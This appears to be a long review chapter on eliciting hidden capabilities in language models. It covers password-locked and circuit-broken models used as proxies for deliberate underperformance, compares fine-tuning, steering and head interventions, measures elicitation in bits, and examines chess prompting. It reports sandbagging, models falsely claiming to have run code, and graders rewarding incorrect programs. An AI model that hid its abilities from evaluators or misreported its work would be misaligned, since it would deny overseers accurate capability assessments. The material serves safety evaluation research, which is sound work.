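On the three main tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The models trained on the same few examples many times, up to 1,024 passes when there was only one. Greenblatt and colleagues picked the number of passes that gave the best test results, which probably inflates the scores slightly.

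Eliciting MMLU performance took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer is one letter out of four, which contains at most two bits of information and is easy to memorise. In a long answer, by contrast, every token gives the model information about which kind of response to give. The number of examples needed is therefore a poor measure of how deeply a skill is hidden, unless the tasks being compared have similar answers.

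Fine-tuning on good demonstrations brought the models close to their ceiling on every main task except explaining mistakes, where a large gap remained. The strong model for that task had been trained partly with reinforcement learning and wrote better explanations than the reference answers. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong model's own answers as demonstrations, the gap almost disappeared. The quality of the reference answers had limited performance, which an evaluator who didn't know the ceiling could easily have missed.

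Poorer demonstrations caused the same problem on a larger scale. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older, weaker model. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their ceiling, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a conclusion from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

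Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked model on demonstrations from the weak model, which should have taught it nothing new. Accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four main tasks. Some of the recovery in the other experiments may therefore come from further training disrupting the lock, regardless of what the examples contain. They estimate that this effect explains only a small fraction of what good demonstrations recovered.

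### Rewards without demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues next assumed that nobody could supply good answers but that a program could recognise them. Besides expert iteration, they used a method that samples two answers to each problem and trains the model to prefer the better one. Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and explaining mistakes if the weak model being imitated was good enough.

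Pythia-1B was so poor at mathematics that a model locked to imitate it rarely found a solution to reinforce, and recovery was much worse. In an extreme version, the locked model imitated a fixed random distribution over tokens, and reinforcement learning could not find good answers even though the password still unlocked the strong model's skill. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail on a model that has the capability, simply because the model starts too far from a correct answer.

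A few demonstrations of middling quality often fixed this. Models trained first on demonstrations and then on rewards tended to reach high scores in fewer steps than models trained on rewards alone. The results also depended on the trainers, who could not get PPO, a standard algorithm, to work well.

### Skills the training did not cover

Fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked others. Greenblatt and colleagues gave locked models 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, and the models recovered just as well on the remaining areas. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one raised accuracy on the other. On MMLU, the amount of transfer depended on the subject. Unlocking transferred even when each subject had its own password, though those locks were weaker to begin with.

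Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a model represents giving correct answers in general more prominently than giving correct answers in a particular subject such as biology, so the training switches on the general habit. If that is right, an evaluator may be able to unlock a hazardous skill with harmless examples. However, locking also generalized. Without the password, a model performed poorly even on a subject it had never seen during locking, and demonstrations from that subject unlocked it about as efficiently as usual.

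### Comparing fine-tuning with prompting and steering

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs but not its weights. The study used password-locked models and a tougher type made by circuit-breaking, which trains both the internal activity and the output to differ when the password is missing.

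On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill from both types of model, but steering did not. On programming, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever an evaluator can do it.

The length of the answer probably explains much of this difference. A prompt has to change only one letter in a multiple-choice test, but in a program it has to keep the model working properly over hundreds of tokens, and one slip can ruin the result. Longer answers help fine-tuning, because long demonstrations contain more to learn from. The way a model is locked also matters. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their MMLU model to answer badly even after seeing a correct example, so worked examples would be less likely to unlock it than a model without that training. They also warn that their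 models are a poor test of prompting in general, since they made no special effort to make the models resist it.

The poor result for steering now looks like a problem with one way of doing it. Steering usually adds a fixed amount to the model's activity along some direction. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, set the activity to a particular value instead. If $h$ is the activity at some layer and $v$ is a direction of length one that separates locked from unlocked behaviour, they replace $h$ with

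$$h - (h^{\top}v)\,v + t^{*}v$$

The middle term removes the model's activity along $v$, and the last term adds $t^*$, the value typical of the unlocked model. In one small model, the locked value was −28 and the unlocked value was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero covers only 29% of the distance, which explains why that simpler operation often failed.

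With this method, Le and colleagues recovered 94–101% of the gap on eleven models locked on multiple-choice questions, compared with 90–103% for fine-tuning. The method also recovered 94% and 99% on two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on a third. On programming, it recovered 92–105% in three models that specialise in code and 39% in a general-purpose model.

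The comparison with fine-tuning is not quite even, because Le and colleagues measured the unlocked value with the password in the prompt, and an evaluator who has the password can simply use it. The method needed only a few pairs of locked and unlocked examples, which could come from school science even when the test was about hazardous biology. Without the password, it recovered only about 28% of the gap on hazardous knowledge.

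Le and colleagues also found direct evidence that multiple choice can exaggerate recovery. On a circuit-broken model from Hofstätter and colleagues, steering appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at the answer letter. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and steering recovered 35% of the gap if they counted only coherent answers.

### Intervening on attention heads

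In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved in hiding a skill. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers recorded every head's output while a model answered the same 400 questions twice, once when told to answer correctly and once when told to answer wrongly. They treated heads whose outputs rose and fell together as connected and sorted the heads into groups. Then they switched off the heads that lost the most connections within their group when the model answered wrongly.

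Switching off the selected heads raised MMLU accuracy from 24.3% to 53.0% for Mistral-24B and from 27.3% to 64.8% for Qwen3-32B, while both models were still instructed to answer wrongly. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. Niyigaba and colleagues then trained small adjustments to the selected heads on four correct demonstrations, which brought the two models to 71.4% and 70.3%. Full fine-tuning on four demonstrations averaged 68.1% and 63.6% and varied much more between runs. With sixteen demonstrations, full fine-tuning did better than the head method on Qwen3-32B (73.8% against 71.5%) but not on Mistral-24B.

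They also tested the methods on Mistral models with a password lock or a circuit-broken one, and here they found the important heads without using the password. The accuracies on multiple-choice questions, in percent, were:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first words of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
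| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Trained adjustments to selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Both ways of prompting beat full fine-tuning by a wide margin on the password-locked models. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights did better than full fine-tuning but still reached only 39.2% and 21.5%. Four demonstrations are very few for multiple choice, where Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds, so these results do not necessarily contradict the earlier advice to prefer fine-tuning. They do not show how it would compare with enough examples. An evaluator with only a few answer letters should also try prompting or the head method.

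Switching off heads helped much less with long answers. On a mathematics model that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked, it gave only 10.9% accuracy, although they found that a single demonstration often recovers most of the hidden performance on that task.

### Whether artificial locks are too easy

The main objection to these experiments is that the experimenters put the hidden skill there. A locked model has been trained to give excellent answers, with a simple password rule determining when it gives them. A model that plays chess badly in conversation, or never produces a useful approach to a problem, may have no such ready-made answers. Its skill could be harder to elicit, in which case success with locked models would make elicitation look easier than it is.

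Greenblatt and colleagues largely accept this. They say that hidden skills in ordinary models may depend on context in much more complicated ways, that good answers may be less prominent among the model's possible outputs, and that reinforcement learning may find no good attempts to build on. In a commentary on the paper, Roger and Greenblatt add that locked models are not an especially good proxy for models that underperform by accident, but they still consider them a useful check. A method that cannot recover a skill hidden behind a simple lock deserves little trust on harder cases, while success on locked models is weaker evidence that a method will work on those cases. Locked models more closely resemble models that underperform deliberately, but deliberate underperformance could also work differently inside the model.

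Roger and Greenblatt's experiment addresses a narrower worry, that fine-tuning makes only shallow changes, so a lock made by fine-tuning is easy to remove. Using the toy task, they trained some small models with the lock from the start and locked others only after they had learned the task. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent, but the number of demonstrations was still small. These models had only 18 million parameters, and they too had seen correct answers alongside a password, so the experiment doesn't answer the broader objection. Roger and Greenblatt also suggest that future models could be easier to unlock, since more capable models generally learn from fewer examples.

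Later results give the objection some support. Le and colleagues found that the direction separating locked from unlocked behaviour depends on how the skill was hidden. A direction found in a model told to answer wrongly recovered almost none of the performance gap in a password-locked model. When reinforcement learning had spread the suppression across a whole written answer, their method failed in three of four usable runs. Natural ways of hiding a skill could differ even more than these two artificial ones do.

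Evidence from models without a lock is harder to interpret. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B learned substantially from reinforcement learning under weak supervision, such as very few problems or majority votes in place of known answers, only after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. Fine-tuning on final answers alone was not enough. This fits the worry that an ordinary model may not explore well enough, but the written reasoning may also have taught the model something new. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning brought out naturally hidden behaviours, such as false claims to have run code, but those are propensities, not skills.

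### When a fine-tuned score is good evidence of a ceiling

A score after fine-tuning is still a lower bound on what the model can do. It is good evidence of the model's ceiling only if the training had a fair chance of reaching it. With demonstrations, this requires answers at least as good as the best the model could give. The models trained on Llama 7B's answers levelled off well below their known ceiling, so a score that no longer rises with extra examples may still be too low. Reinforcement learning after the demonstrations is a useful further check, because a clear rise would show that the demonstrations had been limiting the score.

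Training with rewards works only if the model sometimes succeeds and the grader recognises real success. Greenblatt and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings as the reward for programming tasks. Learning was faster at first, but performance eventually fell because the programs with the highest ratings were not always correct. This is a particular problem for essays and advice, which can't be run to check whether they work.

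The amount of training has to suit the task, and one run is not enough. When Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on four demonstrations, its accuracy on a school science test averaged 77.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 32.4 points. A researcher who did only one run could have concluded either that the model knew the subject well or that it knew very little.

Demonstrations should also come from the task being tested where possible. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that one correct demonstration from that task fully unlocked every locked model it was tried on, but warns that open-ended tasks may have no reference answers of that quality.

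Evaluators can check the procedure by locking the same skill in a similar model and trying to recover it with the same data and effort. The check is more convincing if it includes a lock that is hard to undo by fine-tuning. On circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues built, fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the performance gap, although the models still performed almost normally with the password. Treating the fine-tuned score as a ceiling would have badly underestimated what these models could do.

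Greenblatt and colleagues note that this kind of fine-tuning does not show what a model could do with tools, a scaffold or a much larger training run, so the evaluator should put the fine-tuned model in the best scaffold a realistic user would have. If the training taught the model the skill, the resulting score is also weak evidence of the original model's latent capability. Researchers try to assess this possibility from how many bits of information or how many changed parameters the improvement required.

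## Telling elicitation apart from teaching

When a model scores higher after fine-tuning, the training may have brought out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Two models might both score 10% before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, even though one had learned the subject from its original training data and the other learned it from the fine-tuning examples. The difference matters when judging the risk of releasing a model, because someone with a handful of examples and little computing power may be able to bring out a latent dangerous skill, but would need enough good data to teach the model a skill it lacks.

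Researchers have tried to tell elicitation apart from teaching by measuring how much information the training had to add. Eliciting a skill the model already has should take far less information than teaching it a new one.

### Counting trained parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned small numbers of randomly chosen parameters and measured how much this closed the performance gap between the original model and the same model with all its parameters fine-tuned. Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. The pattern held across several task types and model families.

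The small size of the change points to elicitation. A hundred 32-bit parameters can store at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about as much as 400 letters of plain text. A French–English dictionary would not fit in that space, so a model that translates well after such a small change must have had most of the vocabulary already.

Part of the first half of the gap may come from learning the answer format. A model trained only to continue text may ramble when the grader expects a single letter, and correcting that habit raises the score without revealing much knowledge of the subject. The ceiling is also less certain than in experiments with password-locked models, because full fine-tuning may have taught the model something. The number of parameters is only a rough measure of information, since training may change some weights a lot and others hardly at all.

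### Counting bits

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures the information more directly. Excess description length (EDL) is the number of bits of generalizable information a model takes up from its fine-tuning data. The paper defines it through prequential (short for "predictive sequential") coding, a way of sending data one item at a time.

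Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the answers to a list of training questions. Bob has the questions, and both have identical copies of the model. They use the model's predictions as a code, in which an answer with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. An answer with probability 50% takes 1 bit, and one with probability 12.5% takes 3 bits. This number of bits is also the model's loss on the example, which training is meant to reduce. After each answer, Alice and Bob train their copies on it in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical and later answers tend to take fewer bits. By the end, Bob has the trained model, although Alice sent him only the answers.

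Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it. Alice's whole message then takes $\sum_i \ell_i$ bits. Part of that cost would remain even with the finished model, which is still unsure about new questions. If its average loss on new examples is $L_{\text{test}}$, sending $n$ fresh answers would take $n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$ bits. Subtracting this leaves the information the model has absorbed and can use on new questions:

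$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Training may go through the data many more times before the final test, but $\ell_i$ always refers to the model's first encounter with an example.

In an invented case with four examples, the losses are 3.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the final test loss is 0.5. The differences are 2.5, 0.1, 0 and 0, so the EDL is 2.6 bits. Nearly all of it comes from the first example, as expected if the model could already do the task and only had to identify which task was wanted. In a second case, the model needs 200 examples, its loss on them averages 1.5 bits, and the final test loss is again 0.5. The EDL is 200 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 200 bits. Both models end up equally good at the task, but the second needed about 77 times as much information, which looks more like teaching.

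Even a yes-or-no answer can provide more than one bit of information if the model gave it a probability below one half. Suppose a model gives equal probability to eight readings of a task, and only one of them implies "yes" to the first question. A "yes" provides 3 bits and leaves one reading, while a "no" provides only 0.19 bits and leaves seven. The average is 0.54 bits. A yes-or-no label can never average more than one bit, though Donoway and colleagues sometimes write as if it could average many. Their main point still holds, because a single well-chosen example can be enough for a model to identify which of its existing skills to use.

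### Random labels and answer formats

If EDL measures learning that carries over to new questions, it should be close to zero when there is nothing to learn. We can test this with random labels. Suppose each of 200 questions has four options and someone picks the "correct" one at random. A sensible model gives every option a probability of 25%, so Alice's message takes 200 × 2 = 400 bits. Each new answer still takes 2 bits with the finished model, so another 200 would also take 400 bits, and the EDL is zero. The model may memorise all 200 answers on later passes through the data, but that doesn't reduce the number of bits used on the first pass or help with new questions. If memorising makes the model overconfident on new questions, the EDL can be negative.

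The answer format is a source of error because learning it generalizes to new examples and so adds to the EDL. A model that has never seen "The answer is X" assigns those words a low probability at first but learns them within a few examples. If this adds 20 bits to the EDL, all of them early, that is 2 bits per example over 10 examples and 0.1 over 200. The format therefore makes the EDL per example high at first, and it drops as the dataset grows. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself, or putting all answers into a standard form first.

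The burst is a problem because they also expect EDL per example to fall in elicitation, where the first few examples produce most of the improvement. In teaching, they expect it to rise for a while. They explain this with a simplified task made up of separate facts, each learned completely from one example. If there are 100 facts and each saves 1 bit when learned, their formula gives an EDL of about 0.09 bits per example after 20 examples, a peak of 0.30 after about 180, and 0.10 after 1,000. The early value is low because a model trained on 20 examples still doesn't know most of the facts, so its test loss stays high and little of what Alice sent exceeds it. A researcher who stopped at 20 examples of a real task, and included format learning in the EDL, could easily mistake teaching for elicitation.

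### Varying what the model already knows

*Bits That Count* (2026) applied EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When the model already had the skill, a few bits from a single example were often enough to elicit much of its maximum performance. Teaching a model to reach a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

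Testing whether EDL identifies skills a model already had could be circular, because someone must first decide which skills those were. *Bits That Count* addresses this with controlled experiments that vary the model's prior knowledge. Donoway and colleagues describe such a control in their preview of a companion paper, which appears to be *Bits That Count*. They fine-tuned a model on a target task with and without first teaching it multiplication in operator notation. The earlier training changed the pattern on the target task from teaching to elicitation and lowered the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. In another control, they shuffled the labels at random and EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

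The multiplication result is good evidence that EDL responds to prior knowledge and not just to task difficulty. But it has the same weakness as results from password-locked models, because the researchers put the skill into the model themselves.

Many people fine-tune models with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. According to the preview, LoRA falls clearly behind full fine-tuning once the EDL exceeds a threshold, which is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation and more than 1 bit in teaching. Donoway and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for these thresholds yet.

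No general threshold in bits separates elicitation from teaching. EDL depends on the training procedure, so a lower learning rate can raise it for the same model and data. It also stays near zero if training fails, because the final loss is then about as high as the losses along the way. A low EDL therefore suggests elicitation only when performance has improved a lot. Rare skills are also easy to miss, because a rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of questions improves the average loss by only 0.01 bits, even if those are the questions a safety evaluator cares about.

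Some skills fall between elicitation and teaching. A model may know every step of a procedure but be unable to combine them, and a few bits of training may then let it do something it could not do before. Much of the argument over whether reinforcement learning elicits or teaches concerns cases like this.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for training on demonstrations and say that extending it to reinforcement learning needs more work. Researchers studying reinforcement learning have mostly sampled the original model many times on each problem. If it already solves a problem in a few of those attempts, training may only make those successes more frequent.

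In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with rewards from an automatic checker with the models they started from, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

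The two curves can cross because training can make some problems easier and others harder. Suppose a model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these to 95% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 26% to 47.5%. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost always solves both, but the trained model solves only A.

A high pass@k can come from lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution had valid reasoning. They also tested a distilled model, meaning one trained on written reasoning from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. It beat the base model at every number of attempts. This supports their case because it shows that the comparison can detect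 new ability when training adds it.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already within the base model's range, partly because the base model assigned a high probability to their answers, but they measured this on answers to only two problems. The study covers open models and training methods from early 2025 or before, and it leaves open whether much longer training would eventually take a model beyond the base model's range. Yue and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has discovered new strategies in games such as Go, and suggest that language models may lack good ways to explore or enough interaction with an environment.

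The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a stronger argument from the same side, that reinforcement learning can't extend a model's reasoning because it never introduces tokens outside the model's existing distribution. Being limited to that distribution excludes very little by itself, because a language model gives nearly every possible continuation some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would hit on a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. The argument therefore needs a threshold for how unlikely a solution must be before the model counts as unable to produce it.

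Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make such a distinction in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* and conclude that reinforcement learning does add ability. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Training has only made existing steps more reliable, but the model now sometimes solves a problem that had looked hopeless.

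To test this, they invented algebraic puzzles that no model would have seen before. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on puzzles with a single operation, then tested them on 800 puzzles with two to five operations. The trained models found solutions they could not find before training, and their success on the longer puzzles correlated (between 0.69 and 0.96) with the product of their success rates on single steps. Some individual skills got worse as the average improved, which is consistent with the losses Yue and colleagues saw.

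Whether an ability counts as new depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model's success rate on it is below about 2.3%, the highest rate that is still plausible after 128 failures in a row. But a model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues, who used up to 1,024 attempts in some tests, would probably say the model could already solve that problem.

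In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a single training run of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, from step 200 to step 2,600 of reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Accuracy on one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as a sign that breadth need not shrink. However, the pass@256 comparison used 128 problems, so the rise amounts to three problems and could be noise. They also took their first measurement at step 200, so they can't say what the earlier steps did.

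Bangera and Gupta also planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's working and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 stages of training, so training had apparently not made the model's internal signal of a mistake clearer. The model's activity at the final answer did change. They conclude that training changed the model's output but not its reasoning, which is a lot to infer from one kind of mistake signal in a model that improved by only 3 points.

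*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports evidence that training can teach new reasoning behaviour. It identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and interprets them as built from scratch. Other features were present in the base model and only grew stronger. However, the 13 features might have existed earlier and served some other purpose, in which case training gave them a new use.

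Reinforcement learning often seems to make a model more reliable at steps it can already perform, which can be enough for it to solve longer problems that it previously couldn't solve in any practical number of attempts. Evidence that it teaches completely new skills is weaker, and *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) calls the extent of such learning unclear. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of a capability doesn't settle the question, because a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts isn't giving high-quality responses to that prompt, but a better prompt might exist. Evaluators can usefully report how many attempts the original model needed and whether a realistic user could recognise the successful one.

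### When a prompt or scaffold supplies the skill

Prompts and scaffolds raise the same problem, and they leave no changed weights to measure. A scaffold can contribute skill less visibly than a dictionary in the prompt does. For example, a chess scaffold might let the model choose only from moves that don't immediately lose a piece. The model's results would improve, but part of the improvement would come from the programmer's knowledge of chess. Even a checker that picks the right answer out of a hundred attempts contributes the ability to recognise a right answer.

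At the other extreme, a scaffold might return only what the model itself produced. The harness behind GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is close to this case. Rodionov's script for restarting games falls between the two extremes, since it only enforced a rule the agent already had.

One way to find out how much a scaffold contributes is to replace the strong model with a much weaker one, or with a program that chooses at random. Suppose a scaffold raises a strong model's score from 20 to 80. If random choices in the same scaffold score 75, most of the skill is in the scaffold. If they score 5, the strong model is contributing something essential, but the scaffold may still contain part of the skill. Similarly, a good reader who passes an open-book exam may have known nothing about the subject beforehand, even though the book would be no use to someone who can't read.

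A second check is to test the scaffold on tasks its designers had not seen. The hand-crafted harness for Claude Opus 4.6 failed this check on an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game. An evaluator can apply the random-label control to worked examples in a prompt by shuffling the answers among the questions. If the score rises as much as it did with the correct answers, the examples probably conveyed the format or the topic rather than the skill.

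How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An attacker who can download a scaffold gets its full benefit, whether the skill came from the model or the scaffold, so a test for misuse should include the scaffold. Someone who wants to predict how the model will do on a different task needs to know which part of the performance will remain when the scaffold doesn't suit the task.

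## Chess as a test of elicitation methods

Chess is a well-documented case in which a language model's skill depended on how people prompted it. In September 2023, people found that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played good chess when given the game as a written record, while chat models that were better at most other things, such as GPT-4, struggled to avoid illegal moves. Researchers then tried prompts, fine-tuning, steering and reinforcement learning to bring out chess skill in other models. The models in the 2023 and 2024 experiments are now outdated, but they are still useful for comparing the methods.

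### A model that continued game records

Carlini tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct within days of its release. He gave it games in PGN, a standard text format that lists player details and then the numbered moves. His header named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. The model continued the text, and a small program played the next move from its output. The model made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. Carlini judged that it played at roughly the level of skilled human players but gave no rating. Other early testers estimated about 1,800 Elo.

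The model was predicting likely moves, which are not always good ones. Carlini gave it a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. It replied by bringing out its own king, a terrible move but a common human response to the joke.

Carlini also tested the model on several thousand tactical puzzles taken from real games. He presented each position using either the moves of the real game or an invented sequence of legal but absurd moves that led to the same position. The model solved only half as many puzzles with the absurd sequences. A conventional chess engine would have played the same way in both cases, since its moves depend only on the position. Carlini suggested that the absurd moves may have made the game resemble one between weak players, so that the model predicted weak moves, or that they may have made the model lose track of the pieces. Under the first explanation,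 the model still had the skill and a better prompt might have elicited it, whereas under the second, it no longer had the information it needed.

Carlini's program once gave the model an opponent's kingside castling move, "O-O", without a space after it. The model treated the move as unfinished and added "-O", which turned it into queenside castling. An evaluator who counted this as an illegal move would have blamed the model for a fault in the scaffold.

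### Getting chat models to play

Some chat models could also play chess when given the right prompt. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a prompt that made GPT-3.5 much more likely to play legal moves. Its author remembered GPT-4 needing the prompt too, but found some months later that GPT-4 could play legally for a long time without it. With the prompt, GPT-4 checkmated Stockfish level 1 in 25 moves. This evidence is only anecdotal, because it comes from single games and OpenAI may have updated the model between them.

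In November 2024, Dynomight ran a broader comparison of language models by having them play Stockfish at its lowest setting. Dataconomy (2024) reports that Llama 3.2 3B lost all 50 of its games and that much larger open models did only slightly better. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did much better. Dynomight offered four possible explanations for the difference: instruction training destroys a chess skill that large base models have, OpenAI's model had seen more chess games, its architecture was different, or other kinds of training data compete with chess.

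The comparison may have been unfair to base models. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), every model received the same query. A commenter on *Rauno's Shortform* objected that this query was written as an instruction, whereas testers normally give a base model text to continue. The base models' poor play was therefore weak evidence that they had not learned chess.

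In a follow-up a week later, Dynomight brought GPT-4o's play close to that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by giving it examples and having it repeat the game so far before choosing a move. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that these were the two most effective changes to the prompt, and that just three examples, each with a valid next move, made a large difference. The repetition probably helped because the model wrote out a game record and then only had to continue it. Dynomight also found that listing the legal moves in the prompt made play worse, even though the information was correct and relevant.

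GPT-4o's improvement counts against the idea that instruction training had destroyed its chess skill, but it doesn't explain why other companies' models played so badly. Willison points to GPT-4's training data, where all the chess games were by players rated 1,800 or higher. If a model was trained on few good games, it may have little skill for a prompt to bring out.

### The same game in two formats

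If a prompt's format makes this much difference, one might hope that fine-tuning would remove the problem by teaching the model to use its skill in any format. An experiment in 2024 tested this with gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat version of GPT-3.5. It compared two ways of presenting the same moves in standard chess notation:

- **Game record:** the user's message contains the whole game so far, and the model replies with the next move.
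- **Conversation:** each move is a separate message, with the user playing one side and the model the other.

The researchers chose random points in existing games, from the third turn onwards, and had the model produce the next move. They counted illegal moves and used Stockfish 16 to calculate regret.

Before any fine-tuning, small changes to the instructions greatly affected the rate of illegal moves. Among the chat prompts that almost always produced a readable move, the best gave illegal moves about 5% of the time and the worst a little over 25%. The completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which received a PGN record to continue, made illegal moves about 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black. If errors are independent, the chance of making 40 legal moves in a row is 13% with a 5% error rate and about 90% with a 0.25% error rate.

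It was hard to predict which changes would help. Asking the model to play at 2000 Elo made very little difference, as did telling it that it was White, which was false half the time. Repeating the task at the end of the user's message helped a lot. Including three isolated moves in the instructions to illustrate the notation made play much worse, and one of them, "aRxd3#", should have been "Raxd3#". Dynomight's three examples, which each paired a game with a suitable move, later helped GPT-4o.

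The results for regret differed from those for illegal moves. The researchers could not confidently distinguish the best chat prompts from the completion model by average regret. However, they calculated regret only for legal moves, which can make a model that plays illegal ones look better than it is. Suppose a model has an average regret of 100 centipawns in the hardest fifth of positions and 20 in the rest, for an overall average of 36. A second model that plays identically in the easier positions but makes an illegal move in every hard one would average 20, because the hard positions are excluded. Regret therefore has to be interpreted together with illegal moves.

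The researchers then fine-tuned the chat model separately for each prompt with best-of-N training, in which a model learns from the best of several sampled moves. This removed most of the differences between game-record prompts, and the models trained on those prompts often chose the same moves. However, a large difference remained between the game-record and conversation formats. Models fine-tuned on the conversation format still made more illegal moves, and their regret tended to be higher, though this difference was less clear. They also agreed with the fine-tuned game-record models less often than the original chat model did when it received a game record. None of the fine-tuned chat models made legal moves as consistently as the completion model.

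### Whether fine-tuning had reached a ceiling

The researchers concluded that a model's score after fine-tuning in one format is not a useful upper bound on what it could do in another. They argued that many people trying different formats might find a better one than a single evaluator with a fine-tuning budget could.

One of the researchers behind the password-locked models replied that the title overstated the result, and proposed saying only that fine-tuning had failed to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities. He thought an unusual format could plausibly need many more examples, but would have been surprised if it needed a huge number. He also suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service used a light form of LoRA, so training all the weights might have worked better. GPT-3.5 was probably trained on an enormous amount of chess in the notation that worked best. Most other tasks lack such a dominant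 format, so the gap may be specific to this case.

Another reply noted that fine-tuning often fails because of small details, such as an unlucky random seed. It also defended a weaker version of the claim about ceilings, which is that a serious effort at fine-tuning may still elicit more than an equally serious effort at prompting, even if a single fine-tuning run can miss a skill.

The objections limit how far the result generalizes, but an evaluator could still have made the mistake the researchers describe. Someone who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only on the conversation format and took the score as the model's maximum would have been wrong, because the same model played better from a game record. A convincing test of whether fine-tuning can close the gap between the two formats would increase the number of examples until performance levelled off, train all the weights and repeat the runs. If the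 gap persisted, the conversation format would be an obstacle that fine-tuning could not overcome with more data.

Dynomight's trick of repeating the game also suggests an easier solution, which is to have the model change the format itself by first copying the messages into a single record. This worked on GPT-4o but may not have worked as well on GPT-3.5. Still, an evaluator should try converting the task into a form that the model has probably seen often, both before and after fine-tuning.

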